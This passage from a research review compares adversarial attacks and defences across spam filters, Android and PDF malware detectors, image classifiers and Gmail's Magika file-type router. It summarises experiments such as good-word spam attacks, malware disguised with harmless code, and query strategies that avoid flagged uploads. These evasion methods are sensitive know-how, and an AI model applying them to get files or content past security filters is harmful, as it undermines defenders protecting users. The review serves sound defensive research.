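The more accurate filter was easier to beat when the spammer could send test messages, because it gave a few words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek forced its weights to be smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

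A provider that blocked 10% of legitimate mail would soon lose its customers, although some of the 10% in the experiment reflects users' labelling mistakes. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a rate of 5% and found the filters more vulnerable. The table may therefore understate how easily spammers could use good words to get past a filter that blocks little legitimate mail.

### Retraining on the attack

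Lowd and Meek also tested retraining. They split the 10,000 test messages in two, added good words to the spam in one half, and retrained the filters with that half included. Then they attacked the other half. Without retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. The retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much of the disguised spam as the original filters had blocked before any attack.

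This result is encouraging, but the spammer in the experiment used the same list of 1,000 words before and after the retraining. A real spammer would look for new words. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. They also chose the weight of the new examples by checking what worked best on the test data, which makes the result look a little better than it should.

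Training a filter on spam padded with common words can also make it block legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words in spam reduced a filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

The researchers who ran those tests proposed ignoring common words, or trusting a word only if an attacker would struggle to guess that the recipient uses it. A filter would then ignore "meeting" but still give weight to the name of a colleague's project. This suits a filter trained on one person's mail, but the Hotmail filters served all users and so had no personal vocabulary to use.

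### Why an attack on a program can't follow the gradient

An attacker can follow the gradient to alter an image because almost any change to the pixels gives a valid picture. Programs are harder to alter this way. Drebin, a widely studied detector of Android malware, uses yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. The gradient shows which features to change, but the attacker then has to build an app that has those features and still works, and in general no formula converts a list of features back into an app.

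*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions that define a realistic attack on real objects.

| Condition | For a photograph | For an Android app |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can set any pixel to any permitted value | The attacker may be able to add code but not remove it |
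| Preserved semantics | The picture still shows the same thing | The app behaves as before in a set of tests |
| Plausibility | The picture looks natural to a person | The app looks ordinary to an analyst |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives image compression | The change survives a tool that strips out unused code |

Tests have to replace a proof of unchanged behaviour because no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing. The app has to look plausible only if somebody is likely to inspect it, so an attacker facing a fully automatic detector may be able to ignore this requirement.

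Any change that meets these conditions usually brings others with it. Suppose the attacker wants to add a function call that is common in harmless apps. The call needs valid parameters and supporting code, and these have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where z is the original app, T is the sequence of changes to it, and φ turns an app into the list of features that the detector reads. The original features are x, the change that the attacker wanted is δ, and η stands for the side effects. If the function call lowers the suspicion score by 0.5 and its supporting code raises it by 0.2, the attacker gains 0.3. If the supporting code raises it by 0.6, the attack makes matters worse. For images η is zero, because an attacker can change one pixel and leave the rest alone.

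A successful attack on the features alone proves little about a malware detector, because the changed features may not correspond to any working app. However, if no permitted change of features fools the detector, no real app can fool it by such changes either.

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked the Android malware detector Drebin with real apps. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector. Their program disguised malicious apps by adding code from harmless ones, in places where it would never run. It succeeded for every app it could process without a software error, usually in less than 100 seconds. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but not that every part of them worked.

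They also attacked a hardened version of Drebin, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack did change more features, but it succeeded just as often, and the apps looked hardly any more unusual. Adding one harmless component can add dozens of features, so the number of changed features greatly overstated the attacker's effort. Even without an attack, the hardened version detected fewer malicious apps. Of the 5,952 in the test, it detected 4,108 (69%), while ordinary Drebin detected 5,330 (90%).

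### Malicious PDF files

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, used a method that doesn't need the gradient. They attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files, Hidost and an open-source imitation of PDFrate. PDFrate takes a vote among many decision trees that use 135 features, such as the number of fonts in a file. Hidost checks which of 6,087 structural elements a file contains. Šrndić and Laskov developed Hidost, and in 2013 it resisted almost all of their attacks.

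Xu and colleagues started with 500 malicious files, or seeds, that both detectors recognised. Their program made random changes to copies of each seed and looked up the detector's score for each copy. Its oracle ran each copy in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and checked whether the copy still tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original. The program discarded copies that had stopped working and kept changing the promising ones until the detector classified one as harmless.

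For each of the 500 seeds, the search found a working variant that evaded PDFrate and one that evaded Hidost. On one desktop computer, the search took just under six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. Running the files took most of that time. For 162 of the seeds, one of two single-step changes was enough to evade PDFrate. Adding an ordinary page, one of those two changes, was enough for 155.

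In one example, adding pages to a malicious PDF lowered its PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43, where anything above 0.5 counts as malicious. The increase in the number of fonts, from 0 to 70, had the largest effect. Most of the malware in the training data contained no text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malice, even though fonts have nothing to do with the harm a file does.

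Evading Hidost generally took fewer changes than evading PDFrate. The longest successful sequence had 85 changes for Hidost and 354 for PDFrate. Hidost's designers had claimed that it could resist attacks that only add elements, but 761 of the 2,859 disguised files that evaded it were made only by adding elements.

The seeds were not a random sample, because Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious files from a public archive and excluded most of them for doing nothing visible in the virtual machine. They argue that this selection doesn't weaken the result, since a malware author knows what a file should do and can easily check it. The oracle was also imperfect. When the researchers ran each seed ten times, 95% of the runs on average showed the same behaviour, but only half did for the least consistent seeds.

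Before any attack, PDFrate detected 1,378 of the 1,384 usable malicious files, while Hidost detected only 502. PDFrate's training files came from the same archive as these files, while Hidost's came from elsewhere. PDFrate's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar malware.

### Features that the payload can't do without

Xu and colleagues concluded that a detector should drop features that attackers can change without harming the payload, but it is hard to find features that attackers can't change this way. For example, PDFrate counts the keywords that mark JavaScript, the programming language most PDF malware uses for its attack. Attackers did not need these keywords, because Adobe's reader ran the scripts without them, and the search found disguises that removed them.

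Across all the disguises that evaded PDFrate, 68 of its 135 features changed. The other 67 aren't necessarily safe, since evasion may not have required changing them. Xu and colleagues suspected that none of the features in either detector would withstand attack. They recommended features that reflect what a file does, but didn't build a detector that used them.

A detector could run every file and observe its behaviour directly. This comes closest to the payload and is practical, since the desktop computer in the experiment tested about 1,000 files an hour, and about 42 such machines could test a million a day. But it only catches files that act maliciously during the test. Of 9,688 malicious files that contained code for contacting the internet, only 1,414 did so in the virtual machine. Some needed a different version of the reader or a better imitation of the internet, and others may have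 detected the virtual machine and done nothing.

Another approach lets features count only as evidence of malice, so that harmless additions can't lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues note that such detectors for Windows malware have produced many false positives and detected 13% less malware on average.

### Layers of rules

A defender can also apply simple rules before running the model. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack by Grosse and colleagues that only added entries to an app's list of declarations. A rule that deletes unused permissions would undo much of that attack. Antivirus companies often treat a program as malicious just because its author has hidden the code. This deters one common disguise, but it also causes false alarms when honest developers hide code to protect it from copying.

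Adding a second detector may help less than expected. For 388 of the 500 seeds, the disguises that Xu and colleagues found for Hidost also evaded PDFrate, although the search had not used PDFrate. Blocking every file that either detector flagged would therefore have stopped these disguises for only 112 seeds. Disguises made for PDFrate evaded Hidost for only 2 seeds, so most of the protection came from Hidost. A second detector also adds false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly block 1% of harmless files, and do so independently, together they block 1.99%.

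Hiding the detector's score would slow down a search like this one, which depends on knowing whether each change has helped. But the results for the 388 seeds suggest that an attacker can test changes on a surrogate model instead.

Defenders can also make a detector more suspicious by giving it a larger share of malware to learn from. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, tried this with Drebin, testing each version on four years of apps:

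| Malware in the training data | Malicious apps missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 13,251 | 3,201 |
| 55% | 10,409 | 12,053 |
| 95% | 5,878 | 48,891 |

Moving from 10% to 55% produced about three extra false alarms for each extra malicious app that Drebin caught, and moving from 10% to 95% produced about six. That might be acceptable for an app store with staff to review the alarms, but not for a phone that deletes apps automatically.

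### Training on the past, testing on the future

Even at its most suspicious, Drebin missed thousands of malicious apps in that test, although published results for Android detectors look far better. Those results usually take the form of an F₁ score, which combines precision with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector catches):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

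In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) noted that published scores were as high as 0.99 and argued that unrealistic tests had inflated them. The 2024 paper is an extended version of *TESSERACT*.

Most researchers had used cross-validation or something close to it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they shuffle the data, divide it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has been the test set. This is usually harmless for photographs, but it lets a malware detector train on programs that appeared later than the ones it is tested on. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs. After shuffling, nearly every family has members in the training data, whereas a deployed detector has to deal with families that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

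Kan and colleagues measured the difference on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. In cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin, a neural network that reads the same features, scored 0.84. The researchers then trained both on apps from 2014 only, tested them on each of the next 48 months, and summarised the monthly scores f(1) to f(N) by the area under the curve:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

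For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months give (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Over the 48 months, Drebin's result was 0.50 and DeepDrebin's was 0.49.

The decline was very uneven. Drebin's average fell from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.31 at the start of the third year, recovered to 0.55 near the end of the fourth, and fell to 0.14 in the last three months. The choice of period also affected which detector looked better. In the 2018 study, the neural network seemed to age more slowly than the other detectors. In the longer test, it led in the second year but had no advantage overall.

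Nobody updated these detectors for four years, which no antivirus company would allow, so 0.50 measures how fast a detector ages, not how well a maintained one works. The decline doesn't measure evasion either, because Android and harmless apps also changed. Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately shuffled their data when they attacked Drebin. Otherwise, they couldn't have told whether the detector had failed because of the disguise or because of its age.

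### Realistic proportions

The proportion of malware in the test data also strongly affects the F₁ score. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. Among 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it catches 80 and raises 45 false alarms, so its precision is 64% and its F₁ score is 0.71. Among 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, the same detector catches 720 and raises 5 false alarms, so its precision is 99% and its F₁ score is 0.89.

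Kan and colleagues found that Drebin's cross-validation score rose from 0.85 to 0.98 when malware made up 90% of both the training and test data instead of 10%. They chose 10% because estimates of malware's share on Android mostly ranged from 6% to 10%, with one of 16.3% for a large research archive. The right figure depends on the setting. For example, malware can be the majority of files that people download through web links.

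TESSERACT also requires harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period. If the malware is older, a detector can score well by recognising functions that Android introduced later, since only the harmless apps use them.

### Dates, app stores and doubtful labels

A test can follow all of these rules and still give misleading results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compares two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both follow the rules and cover the same years, 2014 to 2018. All five detectors scored higher on APIGraph. The best of them, HCC, averaged 0.91 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent, even though it was trained on one year and tested on the next in both cases.

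One likely cause is where the apps came from. In APIGraph, nearly all the harmless apps were from Google Play and 82% of the malicious ones were from VirusShare, an archive of malware. Chow and colleagues tested the effect with apps from Google Play and from other stores. HCC scored above 0.9 when the harmless apps came from one source and the malicious apps from the other. It scored about 0.1 when the researchers swapped the sources in the test data, because it had largely learned to tell the stores apart. When both kinds of app came from Google Play, it scored 0.81, but a detector trained on Google Play apps and tested on apps from the other stores scored only 0.26.

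The labels are another problem. Researchers usually take them from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs. Kan and colleagues called an app harmless if no program flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and left out the rest. In the archive that Chow and colleagues used, a threshold of four excludes over 56% of the apps that at least one program flags, presumably the hard cases. APIGraph used a threshold of 15. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt it with a threshold of 2, HCC's score fell from 0.84 to 0.77 over the full test period, and from 0.84 to 0.68 over the last 18 months. For Transcendent, changing the threshold made no clear difference.

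Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2, the lowest that earlier work had found stable. Whatever the threshold, the labels still come from other detectors. Malware that every antivirus program misses is labelled harmless, so a new detector that catches it is scored as making a false positive. The labels are therefore most likely to be wrong for the attackers who matter most to a defender. Spam labels have a similar but milder problem. Lowd and Meek avoided reporting raw error rates because users had mislabelled some of their mail, by accident or on purpose, or had disagreed about what counts as spam.

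Even an app's date is uncertain. The date inside the program file is easy to fake, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. The date an app was first submitted to VirusTotal was a poor guide to when it appeared on Google Play, and for malicious apps in 2023 it matched no better than a random later date. Old malware also reappears. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the Transcendent dataset from the archive as it stood in 2019 and as it stood in 2025, using the same rules and the same years, and got different mixtures of malware families.

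Which detector scores higher can also depend on luck in the choice of years. On Transcendent, a detector called MalScan scored 0.83 when trained on data from 2017 and tested on data from 2018, ahead of Drebin's 0.80. In the three earlier pairs of years, MalScan scored between 0.42 and 0.53, and Drebin between 0.63 and 0.75. A paper that reported only the last pair would have wrongly concluded that MalScan was the better detector. Chow and colleagues suggest reporting the average over all such pairs, along with how much the scores vary. They found that 95% of the Android datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations.

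A malware collection has to change to stay realistic, so results from different years are not comparable. Image researchers can avoid this problem by sharing one collection for years, because an old photograph of a ship still shows a ship.

### Old files and simulated attackers

All 500 files in the PDF experiment exploited one of two flaws in Adobe's reader, which date from 2007 and 2009. Attackers wrote these files to get past the defences of the time. They left out fonts because no detector they knew of counted fonts, so a detector trained on the files learned to treat missing fonts as a sign of malware. Attackers would start including fonts once leaving them out got their files detected. High accuracy on such an archive therefore shows how well a detector handles attackers who have never had to adapt to it.

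The simulated attackers are limited in other ways. Lowd and Meek's spammer only adds words and never rewrites the advertisement. The attacker in the Android experiment knows the detector completely but only adds code, because the researchers had no collection of malware with the malicious parts marked. Xu and colleagues' program makes changes blindly, and they point out that a skilled person could still evade a detector that survived it. A successful search is better evidence than a failed one, since it produces a file that works. But malware authors wouldn't necessarily use the same method, since hiding the code or writing a new program might take less effort.

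In all three experiments, the defender also stands still while the attack is under way, without closing accounts or updating the detector.

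## Experiments that apply the same methods to both kinds

Experiments on images use different attacks, defences and measures from experiments on spam and malware, so when their results differ, the cause could be either the task or the method. Several research groups have narrowed down the cause by trying the same method on more than one task.

Attack methods carry over fairly easily once someone replaces the parts that depend on the kind of input. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, write the attacker's problem as

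maximise L(h(x; δ), y) subject to g(δ) ≤ ε.

Here h is an operation that alters the input x, δ holds its settings, and g measures the size of the alteration. If h rotates an image, δ is the number of degrees. If h adds δ to the pixels and g is a norm, the formula gives the usual rules in image research. For spam, h inserts innocent words or misspells suspicious ones, and g counts the affected words. For Windows malware, h changes parts of the file that don't affect what the program does, and g can be the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into the other.

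The search procedure is much the same in each case, but somebody has to work out h for every file format.

### A filter without good words

Defences depend more heavily on the task. The good-word attack relies on the negative weights of innocent words, so Fleshman and colleagues removed them. Their simplest classifier flags an input if

Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ |b|, with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where xᵢ records whether feature i is present, wᵢ is its weight and |b| is the threshold. During training, the developer resets any weight that falls below zero to zero. Innocent features still help to set the threshold, but they have no effect on the score once the classifier is in use.

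In the earlier spam example, the weights of "meeting" and "report" become zero. A draft with "free" and "prize" then scores 3.5, above the threshold of 2.0, however many innocent words the spammer adds. The spammer can still evade the filter by deleting "free" or "prize". But a legitimate message with all four words, which used to score 1.7 and pass, now also scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it.

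The constraint suits a one-sided attacker such as a malware author, who only wants to lower a file's score and can't delete suspicious content without risking damage to the payload. The defence doesn't cover malware authors who rewrite the program or pack it (compress or encrypt it so that a detector can't read the contents).

Fleshman and colleagues tested the constraint on spam filters for two public collections of email and on two malware detectors trained on 2 million files. The two detectors were MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and an n-gram model that looks for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker knew everything about each model but could only add content.

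| Model | Evasion rate, ordinary weights | Evasion rate, non-negative weights | Accuracy without attack, ordinary weights | Accuracy without attack, non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| N-gram model | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The ordinary models were easy to evade. The n-gram model failed on every file after 41 additions, and the two spam filters failed on every message after 7 and 4 added words, respectively.

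The 0.6% for MalConv came from an oversight. The network takes inputs of a fixed length, so shorter files are padded with filler at the end. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, and the network had learned to treat filler as a weak sign of malice. Adding content to a file replaced some of this filler and lowered the score. Giving the filler a value of zero would fix this. The guarantee holds only if adding content to a file never removes anything from the model's input.

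In malware detection, the accuracy loss came mostly from missed malware. MalConv's recall fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while its precision fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. Fleshman and colleagues argue that losing recall is better than losing precision here, because companies that sell security products would rather miss some malware than block harmless files.

Their argument doesn't work for the spam filters. The published precision and recall imply that the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from about 5% to about 15% for the 2006 mail, and from well under 1% to about 7% for the 2007 mail. No email provider could accept such increases. Fleshman and colleagues suggest using an ordinary model normally and switching to the constrained one during an attack, but spam filters are always under attack.

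### The same constraint on images

An image classifier with ten classes has no single bad class that attackers always try to evade. It usually converts its scores into probabilities that sum to one, so an attacker can make "cat" less probable by adding evidence for "potato", without changing the parts of the image that look like a cat. Fleshman and colleagues therefore gave each class its own yes-or-no classifier and required non-negative weights only in the network's final layers.

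Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one percentage point on all four collections. On handwritten digits it went from 99.2% to 98.6%, on CIFAR-10 from 92.3% to 91.6%, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) from 72.2% to 71.7%, and on the larger Tiny ImageNet from 56.6% to 56.3%.

The protection was also slight. The constraint helped against a moderately strong attack designed to make the network confident in one particular wrong answer. On digits and CIFAR-10, this attack always failed if it had to produce a confidence above about 30%. At low confidence, the constrained networks were easier to fool than the ordinary ones. The constraint gave no benefit when any wrong answer counted as a success, even against the fast gradient sign method. When the attack had to produce a particular answer, projected gradient descent defeated the constraint.

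Images lack both conditions that made the defence work on malware. Evidence for one class counts against another, so there is no direction in which scores can safely rise. An attacker can also remove as well as add, since darkening a pixel is as easy as brightening it. Fleshman and colleagues had expected no benefit on images, and they describe classification with many classes as a weakness of their approach.

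### Recovering the lost accuracy

A detector is monotone if adding features can never lower its score:

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Non-negative weights are one way to achieve this. Later researchers have tried to keep at least part of the guarantee while losing less accuracy. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) proposes a weaker condition that covers only insertions into malicious PDF files. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) lets the designer choose which features must be monotone. Its method also limits how far the score can fall when an attacker changes features that can easily be set to any value.

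*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) includes a proof that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that operates on suitably processed features. If an accurate and robust detector exists, a monotone detector can therefore match it, and the accuracy loss in the experiments isn't inevitable. The proof doesn't establish whether such a detector exists for a given task.

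*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that MalSets, a monotone detector of Android malware, performs as well as the best ordinary detectors. The paper attributes the good-word problem to adding up feature scores. Suppose an app has three features with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1, which sum to 1.0. If an attacker adds twenty harmless features with scores of −0.1 each, the sum falls to −1.0, but the largest score is still 0.9. MalSets turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. It feeds these maxima into a final stage whose output never falls when any of them rises.

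The final stage has to be monotone too. MalConv also keeps maxima, but its last layer could give them negative weights, and adding content defeated it.

MalSets also has an advantage in handling drift. Ordinary detectors ignore any feature that wasn't on their list when training ended. In the researchers' collection of 224,965 apps, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. MalSets reads the text of each feature, so it can interpret a new web address or component name.

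None of the five kinds of attack evaded MalSets during a 30-month test period, and MalSets had the highest F₁ score of any detector under attack. The first result follows from the design, because all five attacks only add features, and adding features cannot lower the score MalSets assigns. The F₁ result is the main finding, and other groups will need to reproduce it. Herzog and colleagues leave out attackers who remove or hide code.

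### Training on unrealistic examples

Adversarial training became the standard defence in image recognition partly because altered images are quick to make. Realistic malware takes much longer. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi et al., 2022) reports that projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds to alter the features of one malware example, though the resulting list of numbers may not correspond to any real file. An attack that produces a working file took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, making 10,000 examples takes 20 seconds with the first method and more than five days with the second.

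The researchers tested whether training on examples that are easy to generate protects against realistic attacks. They compared this with training on the same number of realistic examples, then tried generating more of the easy ones.

| Task | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | Did training on cheap examples help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | Projected gradient descent | FENCE, which changes traffic features within set rules | Yes, it protected effectively |
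| Text classification | DeepWordBug, which alters letters within words | TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms | Somewhat |
| Windows malware detection | Projected gradient descent | AIMED, which changes program files | Little or not at all |

Generating more cheap examples didn't close the gap for text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by where the altered examples end up. One factor is direction, meaning whether the cheap attack and the realistic attack push an example the same way. The other is distance, which they call aggressiveness:

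aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xₙₙ).

Here x is the original, x̂ is the altered version, and D is the Euclidean distance. The reference point xₙₙ is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. If the nearest harmless file is 10 units away, an attack that moves a malicious file by 2 units has an aggressiveness of 0.2, and one that moves it by 15 units has an aggressiveness of 1.5.

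For botnets, the unrealistic examples changed the inputs in the same directions as the realistic ones and by about as much. For malware, they changed the inputs in different directions and by much less, so the training prepared the model for the wrong changes. A developer can check the direction and size of the changes on a small batch of realistic examples before spending the compute to generate a large one.

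The explanation fits the results, but it is based on three tasks, and the researchers didn't vary direction and distance separately. Unlike AIMED, which changes actual files, FENCE changes features directly, as projected gradient descent does, and this similarity may explain some of the agreement in the botnet case. What counts as unrealistic also depends on the application. The researchers treated altering letters within words as unrealistic, but spammers were writing "v.ia.g.ra" more than twenty years ago.

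Training on examples that take little compute to generate worked for botnet detection, a problem that exists only because of attackers. Whether a method from image research will fail therefore depends on how closely the changes used in training resemble those the attacker can make, not simply on whether the problem has an inherent attacker.

### Queries that get an attacker caught

Researchers who attack image classifiers as black boxes usually count every query equally. This makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee per query. On a social network that filters pictures, an ordinary holiday photo costs almost nothing to upload, but a banned picture that the filter catches may cost the attacker an account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a different measure:

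cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged),

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of one that the filter catches.

Standard attacks do badly on this measure because they search near the boundary between blocked and allowed images. A typical attack starts with one picture that the filter blocks and one that it allows, then finds the point between them where the decision changes by repeatedly testing the midpoint and discarding half of the range. The filter blocks about half of these tests. The attack then tries many small random changes near the boundary, and the filter blocks about half of those too. Across six attacks on an ImageNet classifier, between 50% and 84% of queries would have been flagged.

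Debenedetti and colleagues compare the search to a puzzle in which one has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, while breaking few eggs. The cautious solution is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. For pictures, the attacker starts from the allowed one and moves in small steps towards the blocked one, which costs one flagged query. A compromise takes large steps first and then small ones, which costs two. With 1,000 possible positions and c₀ set to 1, the costs are roughly as follows:

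| Search | Queries (at most) | Flagged | Cost if c_flagged = 10 | Cost if c_flagged = 1,000 | Cost if c_flagged = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 | 60 | 5,010 | 50,010 |
| Large steps, then small | 63 | 2 | 83 | 2,063 | 20,063 |
| Small steps only | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The step-by-step search changes the ranking of attacks. Without it, OPT, one of the oldest, needed 9,731 queries to get the median change down to an ℓ2 length of 10, with 4,975 flagged. The newer HopSkipJump needed 1,752, with 953 flagged. With the step-by-step search, OPT's flagged queries fell to 686, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953.

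But OPT then needed about 1.7 million unflagged queries. On these figures, it is cheaper than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,300 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so it is unclear which attack is better. They doubt that attacks of this ℓ2 type are worthwhile against real systems.

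An attack that limits the largest change to any pixel did better. The original version, RayS, needed 244 flagged queries on ImageNet at the usual budget of 8/255, and the cautious version needed 103, with only a modest increase in total queries. On a commercial detector of sexual images, with a budget of 32/255, the original made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the cautious version made 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta's rules say, the attacker needs about 12 accounts with the cautious version, instead of 25 with the original.

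Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object in *Rewriting the Budget* that unflagged queries also use up resources. On X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, a million harmless uploads would take about 400 accounts if each account could be used for only one day. The accompanying hundred flagged uploads would use up about 10 accounts.

The method adjusts the search to any cost ratio c*, the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. It tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the allowed picture to the blocked one. This is the midpoint when the costs are equal, and a tenth of the way when a flagged query costs nine times as much. At a ratio of 1,000, ordinary halving, which always tests the midpoint, costs about 2.5 times as much as this search. The method also moves the random tests away from the boundary, into the region that the filter allows, and gives extra weight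 to the few that the filter still blocks.

Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% in some settings. The gain depends on how heavily a flagged query is weighted relative to an ordinary one. At a weight of 2, their version of HopSkipJump reduced the median change to the image from 2.24 to 2.13 for the same weighted total of queries. At a weight of 1,000, it reduced the change from 23.72 to 12.28. They tested the method only on image classifiers, not on a deployed filter.

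Counting flagged queries makes sense for any detection task where the attacker has to go through the defender's system. It would usefully correct Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, which counted blocked and delivered test messages alike. The measure is meaningless for a photo library, where nobody loses an account for uploading an ordinary picture. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who has a private copy of the model, such as a publisher with its own copy of an ad blocker.

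Both papers still follow the usual rules of image research, in which the starting picture is given and the change should be small. The changes that fooled the commercial detector were visible, and the pictures were still recognisably explicit. The experiments therefore compare the effort that particular methods take, and the easiest way past a filter may be one that neither paper tested, such as cropping the picture.

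### A file-type classifier inside Gmail

Identifying a file's type is a recognition task. Even if nobody wrote malware, people would need to know whether a file is a PDF or a spreadsheet, if only to choose a program to open it. Google built and publicly released a neural network for this task, called Magika. Its developers said they did not design it to withstand attacks.

Gmail uses Magika to help decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow, so a quick check looks for known malware, a routing stage identifies the file's type, and a specialised scanner for that type examines it in detail. Google reported that Magika's better accuracy let it send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents. But if Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never receive it.

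Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika rather than the scanners. The version in Gmail had the same parameters as the public release, so they had white-box access. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90% of files in seven common formats without making the files invalid. With the Gmail team's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF between two of their own Gmail accounts.

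That delivery shows a complete attack was possible, but not that it was easy. The researchers chose a malicious file that popular antivirus programs already missed. They also had to work around Gmail's separate checks on file names, and the workaround makes the file harder for some recipients to open.

They then tried several defences, including adversarial training. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and raising the limit to 15 lowered it to below 90%. Even a small loss of accuracy affects many files at Gmail's scale. The attack still succeeded nearly every time once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered.

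Google deployed a different defence, which scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the classifier. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more, and adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who had trained 512 imitations of the defended model, each with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes.

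Comparing that figure with the original 90% overstates the benefit of the scrambling, because the first attacker had the exact model and the second had only imitations. Secrecy alone provides some protection. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika with no other defence and kept the result private, an attacker with one imitation succeeded 35% of the time with 10 bytes. Training more imitations restored most of the attacker's success in that case, but helped much less against the scrambled version.

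The 50-byte limit is also arbitrary. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more, and most common formats have room for more than a thousand altered bytes. The defended model still fails when an attacker changes enough bytes, even at random, and someone who obtained the key could attack it directly. The researchers said they aimed only to make sure that the router was no longer the weakest part of the system.

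They suspect that scrambling hardly reduced accuracy because file types differ so much that their patterns survive it. Telling a malicious PDF from a harmless one depends on subtler differences, so the same defence might ruin a malware detector's accuracy.

### Which conditions explained the results

| Method | Where it worked | Where it didn't | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | Malware, and spam at a high cost in lost mail | Images | Whether attackers want one particular label and mostly add content |
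| Training on cheap altered inputs | Botnet traffic, and text in part | Windows malware | Whether cheap changes resemble realistic ones in direction and distance |
| Counting flagged queries | Filters that penalise users | Photo libraries and private copies of a model | Whether a blocked input costs the attacker anything |
| Small-change attacks from image research | Gmail's file-type classifier | Not tested on the specialised scanners | Whether a wrong answer lets the file avoid a scanner |
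| Secret scrambling | File types | Not tested on subtler tasks | Whether the patterns that separate the classes survive |

Non-negative weights are the only method whose results differ between recognition and detection tasks as the distinction predicts, and even with this method the results were much worse for spam than for malware. For a developer who wants to reuse a method, the conditions in the last column are a better guide than the name of the task. The Gmail study shows that the developer also has to consider how other software uses the model's output, since Magika's own task had no attacker until Gmail used Magika to choose a scanner.

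## Evidence from deployed systems, incidents and practitioners

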